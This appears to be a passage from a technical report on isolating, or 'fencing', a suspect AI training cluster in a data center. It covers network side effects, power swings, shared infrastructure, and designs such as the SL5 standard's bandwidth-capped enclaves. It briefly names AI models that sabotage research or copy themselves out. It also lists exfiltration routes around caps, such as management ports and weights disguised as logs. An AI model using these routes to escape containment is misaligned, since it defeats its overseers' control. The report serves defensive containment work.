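A fence shouldn't cause pauses directly, because a switch normally drops blocked packets rather than holding them. But a faulty or compromised network card inside the fence could cause them by continually sending pause frames. These frames travel only between the card and its switch, so routing tables and access lists wouldn't stop them. As long as other servers in the suspect cluster kept sending data to that card, traffic could back up into the shared switches. Shutting down the card's port would fix the problem.

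Operators have several safeguards:

- **Watchdogs:** Gangidi and colleagues describe software on Meta's leaf and spine switches that detects any pause longer than 200 milliseconds.
- **Large buffers:** Meta's spine switches set aside a large amount of memory for each port, which absorbs short bursts and keeps a pause on one port from blocking the others.
- **Permission to send:** In Meta's training software, the sender waits until the receiver confirms that it has room for the data.
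- **Early slowing:** Spectrum-X network cards measure delays across the network and slow down before pauses can spread.

Meta tested the permission method by having 16 senders transmit to one receiver. No pauses reached the senders during a training-style exchange. When Meta then slowed the receiver to a quarter of its normal speed, the leaf switch absorbed all the resulting congestion.

Meta repeated the first test with a simple traffic generator that sent data without waiting for permission. This time pauses spread through the spine, and the senders spent about 10% of the test paused. An intruder who controlled a server could presumably ignore the training software's rules too, leaving only the safeguards in the switches.

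Serious pause problems seem rare in practice. Gangidi and colleagues report that in four years, production training traffic never caused persistent pauses from Meta's spine switches to its leaves. Khashab and colleagues found no evidence of pause storms in more than two years of running Spectrum-X on some of the largest AI clusters. Neither report covers a case where an intruder deliberately tried to cause such problems.

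### Services that depend on the fenced cluster

Fencing off the cluster can break a service that depends on it, even if the service runs in another part of the building or at another site and shares no switches with the cluster.

Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to partitioning because operators can divide it between clusters. One cluster may generate a model's attempts at tasks while another trains the model on them. If the operator isolates the training cluster, the other can keep generating attempts for a while, but it no longer receives updated versions of the model. Its output becomes less useful, and its GPUs may eventually sit idle. If the operator isolates the cluster that generates attempts, the training cluster runs out of new attempts to train on.

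Such dependencies can extend over long distances when an operator spreads work across several sites, as Microsoft does with Fairwater. Before isolating one site, the operator would need to know which jobs elsewhere exchange data with it.

An inference service, which runs finished models for users, is easier to protect if several clusters run the same model. Load balancers can send requests to the remaining clusters, provided that these have enough spare capacity. If $n$ equal clusters share the work and each runs at a fraction $u$ of its capacity, losing one raises the load on each of the others to

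$$u \times \frac{n}{n-1}$$

If four clusters are each running at 60% of capacity and one becomes unavailable, the remaining three rise to 80%. If the four were running at 80%, the remaining three would need to run at 107%, so some requests would be slow or fail.

Inference clusters that don't need the suspect cluster to answer requests can keep serving the models they already have, but they won't receive new versions while the fence is up. The operator may want to stop those updates anyway, in case the training run has produced a compromised model.

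### When a large job stops drawing power

During training, GPUs use a lot of power while they compute and much less while they wait for one another. They all work in step, so the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls with them. If a fence splits a job, its GPUs stall as they do in a normal wait but don't start computing again, so demand drops no further than usual but stays low.

For a single pod, the drop in power demand is fairly small. Microsoft's racks of 72 GPUs use about 140 kW each, so a pod of 16 racks would use about 2.2 MW. If demand fell by 80%, the building would lose about 1.8 MW of load, which a large data center should easily tolerate.

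Power swings are a bigger problem in frontier runs. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. A large cluster's power draw can drop by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, including when a fault stalls the job. A fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute, so one turbine would need 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to adjust to a 28 MW drop.

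When a training cluster suddenly uses less power, the grid has a surplus until generators adjust. NVIDIA says such sudden changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers. Other workloads in the same data center share its power supply, so the spikes and sags could affect them too. Some electricity companies also limit how quickly a data center may reduce its demand, and can fine it or order it to use less power if its use differs too much from its plan. Such an order could affect every workload in the building.

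Inference produces much smaller power swings than training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create the repeated facility-wide fluctuations that training does. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests this is because inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers.

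### Microsoft's three remedies

Microsoft describes three ways to smooth these swings. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a collaboration between Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains them in detail.

Software gives GPUs extra calculations whenever the main job uses too little power. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a similar program at Meta that can make a GPU use nearly 800 watts. The method wastes energy, and it might fail just when partitioning the cluster makes it necessary. In Microsoft's version, the extra work and the training job share part of the GPU's software environment, so a crash in one can bring down the other.

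**Limits in the GPU.** NVIDIA's GB200 can keep its power above a minimum after work stops, then reduce it gradually. The operator sets the minimum, the waiting time and the rate of decrease. To spread the 28 MW drop from 50,000 GPUs over 2.8 minutes, each GPU would reduce its power by about 3.3 watts per second. The feature doesn't depend on the training software, and a cloud provider can configure it from outside the server. It still wastes energy. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the GPU's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.

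Batteries or capacitors charge when demand falls and discharge when it rises. If the GPUs stop suddenly, this storage can absorb some of the power they no longer use, so that demand on the grid falls gradually. Jensen and colleagues built a small prototype that spread a drop in demand over tens of seconds. Storage wastes little energy, but a system large enough for a complete shutdown would be expensive for such a rare event. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs.

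The location of the energy storage affects the other workloads in the data center. A large battery at the site's grid connection protects outside customers from swings in the cluster's power draw, but the swings still pass through the building's own electrical equipment. Storage in each rack absorbs most of the swing before it reaches that equipment.

Sources disagree somewhat about how long the built-in smoothing lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its service life in some newer NVIDIA racks at one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life in the GB200 reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service. An occasional fence would add little wear, far less than smoothing every training step for months.

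### Shared power panels and cooling

Cutting the power to a suspect cluster is riskier for its neighbors than stopping the cluster's network traffic, because the GPUs could not reduce their power draw gradually and the neighbors might be on the same electrical panel.

Meta's 150 MW site has 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. Each building has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, so a switchboard supplies almost 1,400 GPUs on average, slightly more than the number in one of NVIDIA's pods. Ardestani and colleagues explain that the racks these switchboards supply are an uneven mix of GPU, storage, network and general-purpose equipment. The switchboards also power cooling equipment. Turning one off to stop a cluster could therefore shut down storage or network switches that other jobs need.

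Backup power also varies between sites. Microsoft's Atlanta site has no backup batteries or generators for its GPUs and relies on a very dependable grid connection instead. Google Cloud says one of its sites has backup generators and batteries that can carry clusters through brief interruptions. Other workloads at a site like Google's would probably be less affected if stopping a cluster disturbed the power supply.

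A fence can also cut off the software that keeps power use within safe limits. At Meta, a central program lowers the GPUs' power limits when a switchboard or panel approaches its maximum. If a fence blocked that program's regular signals to a server, the server would automatically return to a preset limit that is safe for the whole site, so its GPUs would not be free to overload a shared panel.

Cooling should be less of a problem. Microsoft's AI servers share one cooling system for the whole facility, but a stopped cluster produces less heat, which leaves more cooling capacity for the other workloads. The operator only needs to keep the cooling controls and leak alarms connected.

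### When a change reaches too far

The software that partitions the cluster can disconnect the wrong machines. In two past cases, network changes disrupted far more than the engineers intended.

Engineers at Meta moved a training cluster to a new system for directing traffic. They reconfigured the spine switches and changed routing and priority settings. According to Gangidi and colleagues, only a few switches then dropped RDMA traffic, but this disrupted some jobs.

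A much larger outage began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 2, 2019, when Google's automated software started maintenance at a single location. The software normally moves or stops jobs on the affected machines. Google Cloud (2019) explains that two configuration errors and a bug turned this routine task into an outage across several regions:

- Google had configured the programs that control its network to stop during maintenance.
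- It had also marked the software that ran those programs as eligible for this type of maintenance.
- Because of the bug, the maintenance software could stop programs in several locations at once.

Google designed its network to keep working for a while without these control programs, and for a few minutes it did. Then routes between some locations disappeared, and the remaining links became congested. Customers' servers in four cloud regions were unreachable throughout the incident. Some Google services couldn't move all their users to healthy regions.

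Engineers received an alert within two minutes but did not find the cause and stop the maintenance software until 1:01 p.m. Their repair tools were competing for bandwidth on the same congested network. They also had to rebuild configuration data that the control programs had lost when they stopped. Full service returned at 4:10 p.m., almost four and a half hours after the maintenance began.

Google turned off the maintenance software until it had better safeguards. It promised to make its management software reject any request to stop jobs in several locations at once, whatever its source. It also planned to keep a copy of the network configuration at each location and to let the network run longer without its control programs.

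With a similar limit, fencing software could reject any command that affected servers outside the named cluster. Google also said it would test its emergency tools against this kind of network failure. An operator whose fencing tools run over the frontend should do the same, because a mistaken fence could cut off the tools needed to remove it.

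## What would a data center built to be fenced look like?

Builders who planned for isolation could avoid much of the sharing that makes a suspect cluster hard to cut off. No published design seems to be meant mainly for emergency fencing. But several designs would permanently isolate AI models from the outside world to prevent theft, and parts of them would also make a cluster easier to fence.

### A standard for stopping theft by states

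The most detailed design is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft. It describes what an AI company would need to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of a scale that the research institute RAND introduced in 2024. A company at that level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Such an operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

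The draft's strictest rules protect a model's weights, or parameters. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, explains that weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they take up terabytes. Nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and they are harder to copy out unnoticed.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, wrote the draft with help from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so this first version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

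The draft also covers AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, and treats them as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defenses against states to also help against these models, but leave measures specific to them for later versions.

### Enclaves inside an air-gapped network

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several data centers and offices. Traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

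Within this network, smaller networks called Weight Enclaves contain every system that works directly with the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning and inference all happen there. Controlled interfaces let code and requests in and results out, under strict rules:

- Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network directly connects two enclaves.
- Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run inside. Staff cannot write and run code there interactively.
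- Experiments that AI models design and run take place on confined machines outside the enclave.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

### How long a bandwidth cap delays a theft

The last rule is a bandwidth cap. Because hardware enforces it, an intruder who controls the software inside can't raise it, and it works even if nobody has noticed the theft. Copying $S$ bytes through a cap of $B$ bits per second takes

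$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

The table compares several caps with the full frontend rate of a 1,152-GPU pod.

| Outbound rate | 1 TB of weights | 18 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 115.2 Tb/s (no cap) | 0.07 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 40 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours | 17 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 4.6 years |

A thief needs only the weights, which make up 2 TB of that checkpoint. They could shrink the weights to 0.5 TB by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. An operator should therefore choose a cap with a wide margin.

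Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a figure for the cap, which they say depends on the size of the model and the threat. A cap also has to allow for slow responses. The University of Bath took almost 19 hours to make its first cut in 2020. In that time, an intruder could copy 1 TB more than eight times at 1 Gb/s, most of it at 100 Mb/s, or less than 1% of it at 1 Mb/s.

Even 93 days may be too short against a state willing to spend years. Keeping 1 TB from leaving within a year would require a cap of about 250 kb/s. Thiergart and colleagues recommend other defenses as well, such as tracking how much data leaves and looking for information hidden in ordinary traffic.

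The cap also has to cover every path out of the pod. If it covered only the frontend, the pod's 288 management ports, at 1 Gb/s each, could together carry out 1 TB in 28 seconds.

### What still has to leave

A cap is practical only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that an operator needs other controls where it does not hold.

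For a training run, it should usually hold. Checkpoints can stay inside, and logs and measurements of progress are small.

Serving customers is harder under a 1 Mb/s cap, which at four bytes per token lets out 31,250 tokens per second, or about 27 for each GPU in the pod. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers pods that produce thousands of tokens per second per GPU, and estimates that serving customers at that rate takes single-digit gigabits per second. That is very little for a data center network, but 1 TB of weights could leave in 27 minutes at 5 Gb/s.

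The draft's main use case avoids part of this problem. It is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways to send out less data:

- removing the model's reasoning from its answers
- combining results before they leave
- sending out only the plan of an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out

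A bandwidth cap does little to protect small secrets. A megabyte of source code would pass through a 1 Mb/s cap in eight seconds. RAND has studied how to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

An attack on a neighboring system may need even less data than that. A cap therefore gives the operator time to respond if someone is stealing weights, but almost none if the cluster is attacking other machines.

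### Which parts would help in an emergency

The enclave's boundary would be the most useful part of the SL5 design for an emergency fence. It defines in advance where the cluster ends, and all permitted traffic crosses it at a few known controlled interfaces. Closing those interfaces would cut off the whole enclave. Because no enclave extends beyond one facility, the operator wouldn't have to look for a backend link to another city.

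What else that cut would stop depends on what the enclave contains. If a company put a training run and an important inference service in the same enclave, both would lose contact with the outside. To fence them separately, the company would need an enclave for each.

The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building, and how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Both questions also matter to the neighbors.

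The air gap is less useful for this purpose. It removes the direct route to the internet, but a compromised cluster could still attack other machines on the SL5 network.

Some of the rules could slow down an emergency response. If only signed code can run in an enclave, staff can't write and run a script on the spot to save a checkpoint or examine a server. They would need tools that were tested and signed beforehand. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, so pulling out a cable at night could mean waiting for a second person.

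Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize critical operations on protected models, which makes it harder for one insider to steal them. Under the NIST guidance they build on, organizations should consider the risks of such a rule when safety requires an immediate response. A sensible compromise would let one person close a fence but require two to reopen it.

The draft's requirements for AI chips might eventually help with fences inside a rack, where changing NVLink partitions disrupts every job. Chips in an enclave would have to authenticate each other before exchanging data, so an operator might be able to isolate a chip by revoking its identity. Revoking it might not stop exchanges already under way. Thiergart and colleagues also say current chips don't meet all the SL5 requirements.

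### Training across several sites

The single-facility rule conflicts with what the largest operators are building. Meta, Microsoft and Google all connect sites so that one training run can use several. Under the SL5 rules, each site would need its own enclave, and any transfer too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible.

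The difficulty with moving data by van is delay more than volume. A van carrying 18 TB of drives on a 12-hour trip averages 3.3 Gb/s, which is faster than any cap in the table. But a run that combines its gradients every ten seconds needs 8,640 exchanges a day, and the van can make at most two trips.

Sending the gradients over the capped link wouldn't work either. Each training step of a 405-billion-parameter model produces 810 GB of gradients, which would take 1.8 hours to send at 1 Gb/s and 75 days at 1 Mb/s.

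Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each site could instead do reinforcement learning separately, with couriers bringing the gradients together once a day. This would be very different from how companies train now.

The draft may still change on this point. It requests evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state. If they could, the ban on connecting enclaves might become unnecessary. Guo and Tomlinson, in NIST's July 2026 draft, also treat training across data centers as a threat in itself, because it exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic.

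Encryption wouldn't contain a compromised cluster, though, so a cluster that spans several sites would still need a place to cut the links between them. Operators seem unlikely to give up multi-site training soon because they have spent so much on it. A more realistic design would send all backend traffic between sites through a small group of switches that the operator can shut down. Meta's backend edge pods, which connect some of its buildings to its other sites, come close to this. Shutting them down would stop a run that spans several buildings, but it would confine the problem to one building.

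### Recommendations from NIST and the Foundation for American Innovation

Guo and Tomlinson ask for much less than the SL5 draft does. They make rate-limited gateways optional and suggest no rate for them. These gateways sit at the edge of the data center, so an intruder could still copy weights to another cluster in the building at full speed. A cap around the enclave would slow that transfer too.

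Several of their other suggestions would affect a fence. One is to monitor how programs inside the data center communicate with each other, which could reveal a compromised cluster sooner.

A data center built to be fenced could also use "zero trust", in which every user, device and program has to keep proving its identity. An operator could then block a cluster from storage and other services by suspending its credentials, as a backup to the network rules. But zero trust could also make a fenced cluster fail sooner, because running programs would have to keep renewing their permissions. The cluster would therefore need its own login service inside the fence.

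Guo and Tomlinson also recommend training software that tolerates faults. In one technique, dynamic replay, the remaining servers recompute only the part of a training step that a failed server was working on, so the job doesn't have to return to its last checkpoint. This could let a run survive if the operator fenced off a few suspect servers, but not if the fence split the job's servers in half.

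More generally, they advise building security in from the start because it costs less than fixing problems later. Their draft covers only the computing environment, while a separate effort covers power, cooling and the building itself. They also note that AI data center security has no established standards yet.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well for ordinary data centers but weren't designed for AI training. They mostly assume that the important traffic crosses the edge of the data center, which isn't true of a training cluster.

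The analysis goes too far when it describes places to inspect traffic and enforce rules as nonexistent in GPU networks, since routing tables and partition keys can block traffic there. Two of its recommendations would directly help with a fence:

- **The management network:** Operators should give it the highest level of protection, because an intruder who controls it can spread through the whole cluster. They also need it to control a fenced cluster.
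- **Checkpoints:** Because a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, operators should tightly control who can read or change the place where they store checkpoints.

The foundation also points out that the cost of lost computing time makes it harder to decide to contain an incident. This is a practical argument for a fence that lets training continue inside, because staff can act on weaker evidence if a false alarm wastes little computing time.

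The analysis covers only data centers with one owner and one tenant, so it doesn't address the harm a fence might do to other customers.

### RAND's design and the missing SL3 standard

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that runs finished models but doesn't train them. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks such a facility could be built now with proven technology. But its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

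Fixed software would be a serious obstacle for a training cluster, where researchers change the code often. Data diodes could be more widely useful. An outward-pointing diode could deliver a fenced cluster's logs to staff without letting anyone send commands in. It would also need a tight bandwidth cap, because a program inside the cluster could disguise model weights as logs.

RAND also seems to be working on a standard for Security Level 3, which would be less demanding than SL5. NIST (2026) listed a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre at a July workshop, but RAND doesn't appear to have published the text.

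### Building it in or adding it later

Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the measures in their draft at short notice. MIRI is more optimistic about existing data centers. It examines how inspectors could check what a cluster is doing under an international agreement on AI. These checks require closing every route that bypasses the monitored cables. In MIRI's example, metal enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment surround groups of eight racks. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster.

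That estimate comes from three weeks of research, and it assumes a guarded building and a tolerance for small leaks of a few kilobits per second. It also leaves out the most difficult part of an emergency fence, which is separating the cluster from the storage and spine switches it shares with its neighbors. An operator can add walls and sensors around a running cluster, but giving it separate switches would probably mean recabling it.

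### Design choices for a separable cluster

Some useful design choices come directly from published recommendations:

- **Known exits with a hardware cap.** Thiergart and colleagues require this for each enclave.
- **No direct network link between protected clusters at different sites.** This is also an SL5 rule, though an expensive one for companies that train across sites.
- **A closely guarded management network.** The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating it and limiting access to the controllers in each server.
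- **Written plans for AI incidents.** The foundation wants these to cover the theft of weights and the sabotage of checkpoints or training data, and to allow for a long recovery.
- **Regular tests of whether data can get out.** The SL5 draft takes this from an existing NIST control.

The other choices are inferences from how clusters, schedulers and shared services behave:

- **The cluster's own leaf and spine switches on both networks.** Cisco's larger layouts already give each pod these. The operator can then close the uplinks without splitting the cluster or disconnecting its neighbors.
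- **Separable storage.** The cluster should have storage inside the fence with room for several checkpoints, and it should reach shared storage over links that the operator can close separately.
- **Local copies of basic services.** A scheduler, name and login services, a time server, software packages and any license server should all be inside the fence. Nothing outside the cluster should depend on these copies.
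- **A management network with its own switches.** It should keep working after every other cut, and so should the cooling controls and leak alarms.
- **Prepared settings.** The operator can write the closed routing profile and the new partition lists in advance, and limit the software that applies them to the named cluster.
- **Rehearsed cuts.** The best time for a first rehearsal is before the cluster's first training run, when a mistake costs little. Staff should time each cut, try to send data across the fence by every route, check that the neighbors' jobs are still running, and then practice reconnecting the cluster. They should repeat the exercise after any major change to the network, because one new cable can open another way out.
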